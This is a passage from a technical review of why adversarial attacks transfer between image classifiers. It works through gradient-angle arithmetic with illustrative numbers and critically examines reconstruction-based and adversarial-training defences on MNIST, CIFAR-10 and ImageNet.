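Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, compare the two kinds of attack using a linear approximation of the target's loss. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's loss. A perturbation δ raises the target's loss by about δ·g. Under an ℓ2 budget, a white-box attacker takes a step of length ε along g, while a transfer attacker takes a step of the same length along ĝ. The changes in the target's loss are

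white-box: ε‖g‖  transferred: ε(ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖ = ε‖g‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, because the step has length ε either way.

A defence can therefore weaken a transferred attack by shortening g or by turning it away from ĝ. Shortening g weakens both attacks by the same factor, but turning it weakens only the transferred one.

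FGSM, the attack Killian and colleagues used, has an ℓ∞ budget, so the formulas are slightly different. The white-box change is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values, and the transferred change is ε · Σᵢ sign(ĝᵢ)gᵢ. If all the values of g have the same size, the ratio of the transferred change to the white-box change is the share of pixels on which the gradients' signs match minus the share on which they differ. Two networks whose signs match on 70% of pixels would have a ratio of 0.4.

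Demontis and colleagues tested their account on several kinds of classifier, including networks that distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the target and the surrogate on separate sets of 5,900 digits and did not query the target. Strongly regularised targets had smaller gradients and were harder to fool. Surrogates produced more successful attacks when their gradients were closer in direction to the target's. They warn against comparing gradient sizes across different learning algorithms, so comparing the gradient sizes of the KCN and the CapsNet, which use different output layers and losses, would mean little.

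They also analyse how much the surrogate's loss at a given point varies when they retrain it on a different sample of data. If the loss varies a lot, an attack may climb to a local peak that exists only in that one surrogate.

### A worked example

To illustrate the formula with made-up numbers, suppose that the gradients of the target and the surrogate each have an on-manifold part of length 1 and an off-manifold part of length 3. The on-manifold parts point in the same direction, and the cosine of the angle between the off-manifold parts is 0.5. Each gradient has length √(1² + 3²) = 3.16, and their scalar product is 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 × 0.5 = 5.5. With ε = 1, the white-box change is 3.16 and the transferred change is 5.5/3.16 = 1.74.

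Now suppose a decoder cuts the off-manifold part of the target's gradient from 3 to 1. The white-box change falls to √2 = 1.41, and the transferred change falls to (1 + 1.5)/3.16 = 0.79. Both fall by about 55%, and cos θ barely changes, from 0.55 to 0.56. But if the loss must change by 1 before the network mislabels the image, the transferred attack now fails while the white-box attack still succeeds.

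At ε = 0.5, the same two targets give the opposite result. All four changes are half as large, and the decoder reduces the white-box change from 1.58 to 0.71 and the transferred change from 0.87 to 0.40. The transferred attack fails with or without the decoder, so the decoder appears to help only against the white-box attack. Killian et al. and Duan et al. could therefore have seen opposite patterns even if their decoders had the same effect on the gradient.

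The budget each attack needs is a better measure of the decoder's effect. It rises by a factor of about 2.2 for both attacks, from 0.32 to 0.71 for the white-box attack and from 0.57 to 1.26 for the transferred one.

### Three explanations for a larger transferred gain

In the example, the gain is larger at ε = 1 because the decoder weakens both attacks equally, but only the weaker attack drops below the threshold of change needed for an error. In a real test set, this threshold differs from image to image, so the effect appears as a difference in accuracy. The gain is largest at budgets where, without the decoder, the attack only just succeeds on many images. The floor and ceiling effects in Kim and colleagues' purification results arise in the same way.

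A turned gradient would give more specific protection. The off-manifold part of the target's gradient has a component of length 1.5 along the surrogate's off-manifold direction and a component of length 2.60 perpendicular to it. To show what turning the gradient requires, the table gives the effect of removing each one separately, with ε = 1.

| Change to the target | White-box change | Transferred change | cos θ |
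|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 1.74 | 0.55 |
| Whole off-manifold part cut to a third | 1.41 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Only the shared component removed | 2.78 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Only the unshared component removed | 1.80 | 1.74 | 0.96 |

Removing the shared component lowers the transferred change by 82% and the white-box change by only 12%. Removing the unshared component has no effect on the transferred attack and lowers the white-box change by 43%, which resembles the pattern Duan and colleagues found. A decoder therefore gives extra protection against transferred attacks only if it suppresses the directions the target shares with the surrogate.

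The linear analysis in the previous section gives a reason to expect the opposite, a larger gain against white-box attacks. Plain reconstruction does not remove the encoder's random initial response to unused directions. These responses would be unrelated in two networks with different random seeds, so an attack computed on one network would gain little from them when used on the other. A method that removed them, such as denoising, would therefore mainly remove a component that the networks don't share. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also divides a surrogate's gradient into a part that transfers between models and a part specific to the surrogate, and places the specific part mainly in high frequencies, which appear in an image as fine speckle. On this account, a decoder that made a network insensitive to speckle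 would do more against white-box attacks than against transferred ones.

A weak surrogate could produce a larger transferred gain without any systematic change in the target. Suppose two targets both have gradients of length 3.16, and their cosines with a poor surrogate happen to be 0.33 and 0.30. At ε = 1, the transferred changes are 1.04 and 0.95. The transferred attack fools the first target but not the second because of a small chance difference in training, while white-box attacks fool both easily. A different surrogate might reverse the order.

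### What happens when researchers control the angle

The strongest evidence that gradient angle affects transfer comes from networks trained to have particular angles between their gradients. Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, trained 16 pairs of small convolutional networks on MNIST. An extra loss pushed the two networks' gradients to be parallel in eight pairs and orthogonal in the other eight. They then ran an iterative sign attack, essentially BIM, on one network in each pair and tested the resulting images on the other. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the orthogonal ones.

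The same paper reports a correlation of 0.99 between cosine and transfer. The researchers inserted autoencoders at up to three places in a network, computed attacks with all three switched on, and tested the resulting images with other combinations switched on. The correlation is less convincing than it sounds because it rests on six combinations, which form two clusters. Combinations with an autoencoder at the input had cosines of 0.65 to 0.77 with the attacked network, compared with 0.19 to 0.25 for those without one. Any other difference between the clusters would correlate with transfer almost as well.

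*Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (Adam, Smirnov and colleagues, 2019) is a better-controlled follow-up. It also kept the two networks' gradients at similar lengths and added pairs with no constraint on the angle between them. The table gives the ranges of the average transfer rates in the two directions, from 20 pairs per row. The version of the Carlini–Wagner attack used in the study aims for confident errors.

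| Goal for the two gradients | Mean cosine | BIM, ε = 1 | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 27–31% | 4–5% |
| Parallel | not listed | 72–74% | 69–70% |
| Orthogonal | 0.00 | 12–13% | 2% |
| Opposite | −0.91 | 44–49% | 46–49% |

Making the gradients orthogonal more than halved the transfer rate of BIM. The last row contradicts the linear formula, which predicts that a perturbation computed on one network will make the other more confident of the correct label. Adam and colleagues point out that the gradients were not exactly opposite. They also suggest that a long step could carry the image past the point where confidence peaks, so that confidence falls again. The second explanation is more plausible, because ε = 1 is far too large for a linear approximation.

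To study gradient length, they also trained one network with a gradient of length 0.1 and others with lengths from 0.5 to 7. Attacks transferred from the length-0.1 network to the length-7 network 77% of the time, but only 14% of the time in the other direction. The formula predicts this order, since the cosine is the same both ways and the target's gradient is 70 times longer in the first case. It does not fully explain the 14%, because attacks on the same length-0.1 network transferred 82% of the time when the surrogate's gradient had length 0.5. The surrogate must have become worse as its gradient grew, perhaps because the angle changed, but they did not measure the angle in this test.

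Later work suggests measuring the angle along the path of an attack as well as at the original image. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) examines attacks that randomly resize the image at each step, and studies which images have a different outcome because of the resizing. Agreement between gradient signs at the original image did not predict individual outcomes for any of the eight pairs of surrogate and target tested on ImageNet, but agreement averaged over the attack's ten steps predicted them weakly for all eight.

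*Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) likewise reports no significant correlation between the cosine at the original inputs and the damage from transferred attacks (rank correlation 0.20, p = 0.70). The researchers were trying to explain an apparent difference in how well attacks transferred between models, but later concluded that it was an artefact of how they had fitted the surrogate. They used power-system data and few model pairs, so the result is only weak evidence about image classifiers. It does show that a poor surrogate can easily create a pattern that looks like a property of the target.

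None of these experiments involved training a classifier with a reconstruction loss and then discarding the decoder. They show that changing the angle can reduce transfer, but not that reconstruction regularisation changes the angle.

### Shared adversarial subspaces

An attacker doesn't need the target's exact gradient, because many directions can fool the same network. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, count how many mutually perpendicular directions work. If an error requires the loss to rise by γ, and the linear approximation holds, the largest number of perpendicular steps of length ε that each achieve it is

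k = (ε‖g‖/γ)²

rounded down, and no more than the number of pixels. In the worked example, with ε = γ = 1, k is 10 without the decoder and 2 with it. Shortening the gradient by 55% therefore removes four fifths of the working directions. A white-box attacker still has one that works, but a transfer attacker is less likely to hit one by aiming at a different network. The threshold effect can thus be strong even when the angle between the gradients stays the same.

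Tramèr and colleagues measured these directions on MNIST with an ℓ2 budget of 5. They found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled a fully connected network, and about 25 of these also fooled a second, deeper network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. For a pair of convolutional networks, 15 directions fooled the first and only about two of these also fooled the second, but random mixtures still fooled the second 63% of the time.

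They also measured the distance between two networks' decision boundaries. In an adversarial direction, the first network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the test image, and the second network's was at most 0.32 farther. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63. An attacker would then need a perturbation of about 2.27 instead of 1.96, and both are well below the budget of 5. A decoder that shifted the boundary by a similar amount would stop transferred attacks only within a narrow range of budgets.

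Two accurate models can be easy to fool in different ways. Tramèr and colleagues constructed an example by altering two central pixels in images of 3s and 7s, so that the pixels had the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. A linear model can't use this pattern, because neither pixel alone predicts the label, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values and use the sign of the product to identify the digit. Before the alteration, attacks transferred between the models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, the linear model still had its old weaknesses, the quadratic model failed when the sign of the central pixels changed, and neither attack worked on the other model.

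Reconstruction regularisation could reduce the transfer of attacks if it led the classifier to rely on features that ordinary networks ignore. The protection would then depend on the attacker's surrogate lacking those features. A surrogate trained with its own decoder on similar data might well learn them too.

### Do two networks with decoders learn the same weaknesses?

In *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wiedeman and Wang (2021) use a Dual Neck Autoencoder to test whether reconstruction by itself makes two networks different. The autoencoder splits into two paths at its narrowest point. A shared encoder partly compresses the image, two separate bottlenecks compress it further, and a shared decoder reconstructs an image from each bottleneck's output. A separately trained classifier labels both reconstructions.

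The training loss penalises the reconstruction errors of both paths and adds a term that discourages the two bottlenecks from holding linearly related features. The term fits a linear regression that predicts one bottleneck's features Z₂ from the other's, and compares the prediction error with the total size of the features:

L_R = log(‖Z₂‖² + c) − log(‖Z₂ − Ẑ₂‖² + c)

where Ẑ₂ is the prediction and c = 0.001 keeps the logarithms finite. The term is large when the prediction is accurate, so training makes the features harder to predict from one another.

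Wiedeman and Wang attacked one path at a time with FGSM and PGD, using budgets up to 0.15 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Without the extra term, attacks that fooled one path almost always fooled the other. With the extra term at a weight of 0.05, the attacks often failed on the second path. Both versions learned to reconstruct images, so the reconstruction loss did not make the paths differ. Clean accuracy fell slightly with the extra term, and many strong attacks still transferred. They say that the method does not guarantee robustness.

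The result suggests that an attacker could recover much of the lost transfer by training a surrogate with a decoder, but the evidence is indirect because the two paths share most of their layers, while a target and a surrogate share none. Kim and colleagues found that perturbations computed on one autoencoder-classifier chain often failed on another, so separately trained decoders may sometimes differ in ways that hinder transfer. Both experiments also keep the decoder at test time.

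Wiedeman and Wang ran a related test with ordinary classifiers. They trained pairs of convolutional networks with a loss that pushed their weights far apart, and found no relation between this distance in weights and the transfer rate. A linear regression could still predict one network's late features from the other's with high accuracy. Adding a loss term that decorrelated the networks' features lowered the transfer rate at all three budgets they tried, while clean accuracy fell from 97% to 94.9%. They propose training a deployed network to have features unlike those of a fixed surrogate. This is a more direct way to resist transfer than adding a decoder, though an attacker could again respond by changing the surrogate.

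### How much depends on the surrogate

The quality of Killian and colleagues' surrogate is unknown. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, show how much the choice of surrogate can matter on CIFAR-10. Attacks made on LeNet, a small network with 76.9% clean accuracy, fooled two better networks, ResNet-20 and DenseNet, only 29% to 31% of the time. Attacks made on one of the better networks fooled the other 72% of the time with FGSM and 86% to 93% of the time with an iterative attack.

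A small surrogate can still produce attacks that transfer well. On MNIST, Wu and colleagues found that attacks made on a fully connected network with two hidden layers fooled other networks about half the time, compared with about 30% for one with eight hidden layers. Demontis and colleagues also recommend simpler surrogates, because the losses of simpler models vary less. LeNet is therefore probably a weak surrogate on CIFAR-10 because of its low accuracy or different architecture, rather than its size alone. Killian and colleagues' surrogate may have been adequate for MNIST but poor for CIFAR-10.

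Wu and colleagues also improved the attack without changing the surrogate, by averaging its gradient over many copies of the image with different random noise added to each. On ImageNet, the averaged gradient had a higher cosine similarity with the target's gradient than the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, averaging raised the FGSM transfer rate from ResNet-20 to DenseNet from 71.6% to 90.0%, but it did not help attacks from LeNet to the better networks. Averaging can remove erratic detail from a surrogate's gradient, but it cannot make up for features the surrogate has not learned.

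In the worked example, the gain is larger against transferred attacks only when the surrogate is of middling quality. At ε = 1, the transferred attack fools the target that lacks the decoder if the cosine between the off-manifold parts is at least 0.24, but fools the target that has the decoder only if the cosine is at least 0.72. Below 0.24 the attack fails against both targets, and above 0.72 it succeeds against both, so the decoder changes the outcome only between those values.

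Training the surrogate the same way as the target is an obvious way to raise the cosine. If the surrogate's off-manifold part also falls from 3 to 1 and the off-manifold cosine stays at 0.5, the changes at ε = 1 are as follows.

| Target | White-box | Plain surrogate | Surrogate with its own decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without decoder | 3.16 | 1.74 | 1.77 |
| With decoder | 1.41 | 0.79 | 1.06 |

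With the matched surrogate, the change is back above 1, so the attack succeeds on the target with the decoder. The attack also does slightly better on the plain target, because more of its step lies in the on-manifold direction that every network shares.

Adversarial training provides a precedent. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarially trained surrogates produce perturbations that fool a wide range of targets, including other adversarially trained networks, and attributes this to the surrogates' use of more general image features. However, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) finds that, across 68 defended CIFAR-10 models, a surrogate's robustness to AutoAttack does not correlate consistently with how well its attacks transfer. The results are compatible because the first paper compares defended surrogates with undefended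 ones, while the second compares only defended ones. A tester should therefore match the target's training method rather than just pick the most robust surrogate.

The measured gain also depends on the attack method. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, notes that attacks that succeed against normally trained targets do not always succeed against defended ones. An attack tuned on normally trained targets could therefore make a network with a decoder look more robust than it is.

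### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The explanations predict different results in the two-by-two experiment described earlier, in which targets with and without a decoder each face surrogates trained with and without decoders. For each target, a tester could record the length of the gradient, its cosine with each surrogate's gradient along the attack path, and the smallest budget at which each attack fools the target on half the images.

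| Measurement | Threshold effect | Turned gradient | Weak surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the target's gradient | Shorter with the decoder | About the same | About the same |
| Cosine with plain surrogates | About the same | Lower with the decoder | Low for both targets |
| Budget needed to fool half the images | Rises by a similar factor for both attacks | Rises mainly for transferred attacks | Varies with the surrogate |
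| Better surrogate without a decoder | Gain appears at smaller budgets | Gain remains | Gain disappears |
| Surrogate with its own decoder | Budget needed still rises, perhaps by less | Gain disappears if networks with decoders share the new direction | Gain varies with the surrogate's quality |

Robust accuracy at a single budget is not enough to distinguish a turned gradient from a shorter one, even with a matched surrogate. In the worked example, adding the decoder shortens the target's gradient but barely changes its angle to the plain surrogate's. The gain at ε = 1 still disappears with the matched surrogate, which could be mistaken for evidence that the gradient turned. The required budget against the matched surrogate still rises from 0.57 to 0.94 when the target has a decoder, because the target's gradient is shorter.

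A turned gradient could also protect against matched surrogates if the decoder made weaknesses differ more from network to network. The gradients of two separately trained networks with decoders would then have a lower cosine than those of two plain networks. This would be the most valuable result for a defender, because an attacker could not undo it by copying the training method. But an attacker could still combine several surrogates. If two networks' gradients are orthogonal and equally long, a step along their average raises each loss by 1/√2 as much as a step of the same size along that network's own gradient, so fooling both networks takes a perturbation only about 1.4 times as large.

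The published data on capsule networks include none of these measurements. The threshold effect and a weak surrogate are the simpler explanations, because a single small surrogate and a fixed list of budgets can produce both. A turned gradient also requires the reconstruction loss to suppress directions that networks share, and no experiment has shown that it does.

### Query attacks are a different test

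A query attack doesn't rely on a surrogate, so the angle θ does not enter into it. An attacker who sees the target's confidence scores can estimate the slope of its loss L along any direction v:

v·g ≈ [L(x + hv) − L(x − hv)] / 2h

where h is a small number. If training with a decoder has turned g, the estimates reveal the new direction. The attacker has no need to know that a decoder was ever there.

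Query attacks need more queries when the gradient is shorter. Suppose the attacker estimates the slope along k perpendicular directions, chosen at random from the 784 in an MNIST image. The estimates capture part of the gradient, with a typical length of √(k/784) · ‖g‖. The table gives the number of directions needed for a loss change of 1 at ε = 1, using targets from the worked example.

| Target | Transferred change | Directions needed |
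|---|---|---|
| No decoder | 1.74 | 78 |
| Off-manifold part cut to a third | 0.79 | 392 |
| Only the shared component removed | 0.32 | 101 |

Each direction takes two queries. Removing the whole off-manifold part raises the number of queries an attacker needs from about 160 to about 780. Removing only the shared component gives much better protection against transfer, but a query attacker then needs only about 200. Duan and colleagues' results with a query attack fit the first case better, since their decoder helped somewhat and extra rounds of queries halved the advantage.

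The Boundary Attack also adapts to the target, although it needs only the final label. An attacker can also improve a transferred attack by using queries to train an imitation of the target, as in Lamb and colleagues' experiment. Tramèr and colleagues note that if the imitation is close enough, any target vulnerable to white-box attacks is also vulnerable to this attacker.

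## Reconstruction combined with adversarial training and used on larger models

Most of the experiments so far compared a network trained with a reconstruction loss to one with no defence. A developer who needs a robust classifier would normally start from adversarial training, which Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, still counts among the most effective defences. The practical value of reconstruction therefore depends on what it adds to adversarial training, and on whether it still helps with larger networks and more varied images than those in MNIST.

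### How robust adversarially trained networks are

Adversarial training runs an attack inside the training loop. For each batch, PGD searches for the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most, and the training step then lowers the loss on the perturbed images:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists the accuracy of such networks under AutoAttack, with entries up to 2024. The table below also includes the original 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues, with figures from a late-2020 edition of the leaderboard, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*. A WideResNet is a ResNet with extra channels. The first number in its name gives the depth and the second gives the width. Swin-L is a transformer with 197 million parameters.

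| Dataset and budget | Network and training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, standard | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Method of Mądry and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, adversarial (2023) | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, adversarial (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, standard | 76.52% | 0.00% |
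| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, adversarial (2020) | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, adversarial (2023) | 78.92% | 59.56% |

As the two zeros suggest, an undefended network should keep almost no accuracy under a strong attack of a size similar to ε = 0.1. Duan and colleagues' undefended ResNet kept about 53% on CIFAR-10 under three steps of BIM at that size, so the attack was probably weak. Their network with the decoder kept about 65% under the same attack, which is close to the best figure in the table but only about 12 points above the undefended ResNet.

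Developers can also improve adversarial training by using more data or a larger model instead of adding a reconstruction loss. With one 2020 method, extra training data raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 from 57.14% to 65.87%. With a 2023 method, moving from a WideResNet-28-10 to a WideResNet-70-16 raised robust accuracy from 67.31% to 70.69%.

In the late-2020 edition of the leaderboard, a penalty method called manifold regularisation has 1.35% robust accuracy and one that regularises the network's input gradients has 0.26%, although both have over 90% clean accuracy. A third method, which penalises the curvature of the loss, reaches 38.50%. None of the three uses a reconstruction loss, but their results show that a penalty can produce almost no robustness or a substantial amount, and that a strong attack is needed to tell the difference.

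RobustBench accepts only defences that have usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop at test time. A convolutional classifier trained with a reconstruction loss meets all three conditions once its decoder is removed, so AutoAttack could test it without modification. Ganjidoost and Orchard's predictive-coding cleaner would fail the third condition, because it adjusts the pixels step by step to reduce its own error.

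### What is left for a decoder to do

The most direct combination puts both losses on the attacked image:

L = L_class(C(E(x + δ)), y) + λ · L_rec(D(E(x + δ)), x)

The decoder learns to rebuild the clean image from the attacked one, so it acts as a denoiser for adversarial rather than random noise. If the target were x + δ instead, the loss would train the encoder to preserve the perturbation.

The main weakness of plain reconstruction is that it leaves the encoder's response unchanged in directions where training images never vary. Denoising avoids this weakness, but attacked images also vary in those directions, so the classification loss in adversarial training already has a gradient there. A denoising loss would therefore partly duplicate the classification loss. Teterwak and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks are easier to invert, which also suggests overlap, because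 these networks already keep more of the information the decoder would need.

The small tests described earlier fit this expectation, since Lamb and colleagues' clean reconstruction loss added almost nothing to adversarial training on MNIST. More recent work on colour images has tested related methods rather than this joint loss.

### An autoencoder inside the training loop

*Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025) puts a pretrained autoencoder in front of a classifier during adversarial training. The autoencoder M is first trained to rebuild clean images with a small squared error, then frozen. The training attack tries to maximise the loss L(F(M(x + δ)), y) over the perturbation δ, where F is the classifier, and F learns to label M(x + δ) correctly. The autoencoder stays in place at test time. The classifier has no reconstruction loss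 of its own, so the method combines purification with adversarial training.

The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances robustness against clean accuracy. Distillation trains a small network to imitate a larger one. The basic version used here includes no attacked images.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
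|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 83.75% | 58.72% | 53.51% | 48.45% |
| With the autoencoder | 82.34% | 79.21% | 82.19% | 82.20% |
| TRADES | 83.03% | 59.11% | 53.60% | 49.82% |
| With the autoencoder | 81.78% | 79.63% | 81.41% | 81.78% |
| Distillation | 87.82% | 41.24% | 9.39% | 1.86% |
| With the autoencoder | 88.46% | 64.52% | 68.10% | 77.74% |

Taken at face value, the results put a small ResNet-18 with the autoencoder more than eight points above the best network in RobustBench's tables. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 19.18% to 33.68%.

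These figures do not measure white-box robustness. Li and colleagues state that the attacker must not know about the autoencoder, because an attacker who targeted both it and the classifier would greatly weaken the defence. The figures also show two warning signs of a misled attack. In all three rows with the autoencoder, single-step FGSM does more damage than PGD or AutoAttack. In the TRADES row, AutoAttack does not lower accuracy at all.

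AutoAttack may have done even less damage than PGD because it normally does not alter images that the attacked network already misclassifies. If Li and colleagues ran it on the classifier without the autoencoder, and that classifier misclassified many unprocessed images, those images would have reached the full system unaltered.

The other warning sign is a transferred attack that succeeds more often than a direct one. Li and colleagues computed perturbations on a ResNet-34 and a VGG-16, both adversarially trained without an autoencoder, and applied them to the ResNet-18, which they had trained for either 110 or 200 epochs.

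| Target | PGD from ResNet-34 | AutoAttack from ResNet-34 | PGD from VGG-16 | AutoAttack from VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 passes | 61.27% | 61.94% | 63.50% | 67.36% |
| 110 passes, with autoencoder | 61.13% | 63.96% | 62.13% | 66.61% |
| 200 passes | 61.13% | 62.79% | 63.26% | 67.71% |
| 200 passes, with autoencoder | 63.46% | 68.02% | 65.31% | 71.09% |

The network with the autoencoder scores 82.20% under direct AutoAttack after 110 passes, but only 61.13% under PGD transferred from the ResNet-34. Its true robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed 61.13%, and a proper white-box attack would probably reduce it well below that. Without the autoencoder, the network scores 48.45% under direct AutoAttack and more than 60% under every transferred attack, so the direct attack is stronger, as is normal.

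The table also gives a cleaner estimate of the autoencoder's effect against transferred attacks. After 110 training passes, the effect ranges from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 2.0. After 200 passes, it is a gain of 2.1 to 5.2 points. Li and colleagues credit their method with a rise from 63.96% to 68.02%, but both networks have the autoencoder and differ only in training length. They did not test attacks from a surrogate with its own autoencoder, so it is unclear whether the remaining gain depends on the attacker using a different kind of network.

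They also argue that the AutoAttack results show resistance to query attacks, because AutoAttack includes one. In practice, a query attacker would send images to the whole system and see the autoencoder's effect in the outputs, even if the autoencoder were kept secret. If AutoAttack queried only the classifier, it did not test the system that users would face.

The autoencoder is hard to keep secret. In case an attacker discovers it, Li and colleagues propose keeping spare autoencoders trained on the same clean images, any of which can replace the original without retraining the classifier. If the autoencoders are this interchangeable, an attacker could try training one too. Li and colleagues assume that perturbations computed on one autoencoder will rarely work on another, and Kim and colleagues' transfer tests on MNIST give this assumption some support.

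It is also unclear whether the autoencoder projects inputs onto the data manifold. For CIFAR-10 it has three convolutional layers with three 3 × 3 filters each, for a total of 252 parameters including biases. No layer listed in the design narrows the representation, and training adds no noise. The linear analysis of autoencoders suggests that such a network would learn to preserve every direction, including those off the manifold.

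As evidence of projection, Li and colleagues compare average activations in the classifier's last normalisation layer for clean and attacked images. With the autoencoder, the correlation between the two approaches 1 as training proceeds. But it would also be high if the attack failed to disturb the classifier.

Wang has a similar problem testing an add-on module for adversarially trained networks, because the module's output can jump when the input changes slightly. Wang therefore runs AutoAttack on several smoother stand-ins for the full system, including the original classifier, and combines the results. Li and colleagues' system would be easier to test, because its autoencoder is differentiable and their training procedure already attacks through it.

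### A manifold constraint that does not rebuild the image

Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, study training sets in which some classes have far fewer images than others. In their main tests, the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest. They argue that when a class has so few images, the training attack moves them into regions where no natural image lies, and making the network robust there is wasted effort.

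Their method gives each class y a small generator G_y, which turns a random code z into a feature vector. The distance between a perturbed image and the class's manifold is

d = min over z of ‖φ(x + δ) − G_y(z)‖²

where φ(x + δ) stands for the features just before the classifier's last layer. The training attack maximises L − λd, with λ now the weight on the distance. It therefore favours perturbations that raise the loss while keeping the features close to something the generator can produce. A separate term spaces the classes' weight vectors at equal angles.

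Searching for the best code resembles reconstruction, and Xian and colleagues call the remaining distance a reconstruction error, but the generator rebuilds features rather than pixels. A network that gave every image of a class the same feature vector could reduce d to zero while discarding everything about the image except its class. Reconstruction regularisation penalises that loss of information, so the two methods push the encoder in different and sometimes opposite directions.

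The published formulas also leave the constraint's effect uncertain. Xian and colleagues train each generator to minimise the squared distance between G_y(z) and the features of a class's images, with z drawn at random and independently of the image. This distance is smallest on average when the generator ignores z and always outputs the class's average feature vector, which would shrink the manifold to a point. However, their results improve when they search longer for z, which would make no difference with a constant generator, so their code may differ from the published formula. In addition, the paper subtracts λd from the loss in the main text but adds it in the proof that the method controls robust risk.

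The table shows accuracy on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 56.10% | 25.90% | 12.10% |
| With the manifold constraint | 56.30% | 27.60% | 15.80% |
| With equal angles | 56.50% | 28.60% | 14.90% |
| With both | 62.30% | 34.60% | 20.00% |

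The manifold constraint alone adds 1.7 points overall and 3.7 points on rare classes. Both components together add 8.7 points, about twice the sum of their separate gains. Clean accuracy also rises by six points, although neither component alone changed it by more than 0.4. Xian and colleagues do not explain this rise. Elsewhere, the paper gives both 31.5% and 37.5% for the full method's AutoAttack accuracy on the same dataset and class imbalance. That six-point difference is more than three times the gain from the manifold constraint, so the 1.7-point gain is weak evidence that the constraint helps. All the attacks were white-box.

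### Rebuilding hidden parts of large images

Masked image modelling pretrains a network to fill in hidden parts of images before it learns to classify. MIMIR, a method from 2023, applies this pretraining to adversarial robustness, and a Swin-L model trained with it ranks first in the ImageNet table of Croce and colleagues.

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-L with MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |
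| Next-best Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| Swin-B with MIMIR | 76.62% | 55.90% |
| Best other Swin-B | 76.16% | 56.16% |

RobustBench evaluates ImageNet models on 5,000 images, so MIMIR's lead with the larger network is six images and its deficit with the smaller one is 13. The sampling error of a single accuracy figure near 60% is about 0.7 points, or 35 images. MIMIR therefore performs about as well as the best alternative, and the table provides no evidence that masked reconstruction does better.

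The competing networks also had large-scale pretraining followed by adversarial training. The comparison is between two complete training procedures, so it cannot show how robust either Swin-L would have been without its pretraining.

MIMIR's score is not evidence for reconstruction regularisation either, because adversarial training may have overwritten what the encoder learned from filling in patches. Separating the effects would take at least three networks with the same architecture and adversarial training. One would start from random weights and another from masked pretraining. The third would also start from masked pretraining but keep the reconstruction loss while learning to classify. The difference in robustness between the last two would measure the regulariser's effect.

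### The dispute over extra tasks

If reconstruction helps mainly because it is a second task, evidence about extra tasks in general is also relevant. Mao and colleagues concluded in 2020 that extra tasks improve robustness, and reconstruction was the second most helpful extra task they tested. Ghamizi and colleagues disputed the general conclusion in 2022, reporting that the benefit is weak under adaptive attacks.

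Part of the disagreement concerns the attacker's goal. In Mao and colleagues' theory, the tasks' gradients partly cancel, but an adaptive attacker can reduce or remove this cancellation by changing the weight on each task or attacking one task alone. The cancellation never protects a classifier whose decoder has been removed, even if the theory holds for networks that perform several tasks at once.

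Mao and colleagues' experiments included attacks on a single task, so the objection does not invalidate the gains they measured, but those gains are small compared with the effect of adversarial training. At a budget of four brightness levels, their street-scene network kept 21% of its clean score under 100-step PGD without reconstruction and 23% with it. The adversarially trained Swin-L in the first table keeps 75% of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget. Labelling a whole image is a different task from labelling every pixel, so this comparison gives only a rough sense of scale.

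### How much room is left against black-box attacks

Killian and colleagues thought that reconstruction helped most against black-box attacks. On ImageNet, adversarial training already stops most of these attacks. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 13 black-box attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, with a budget of 4/255. The best attacks fooled the ordinary network on 81% to 90% of images, but none reached 17% on the adversarially trained network.

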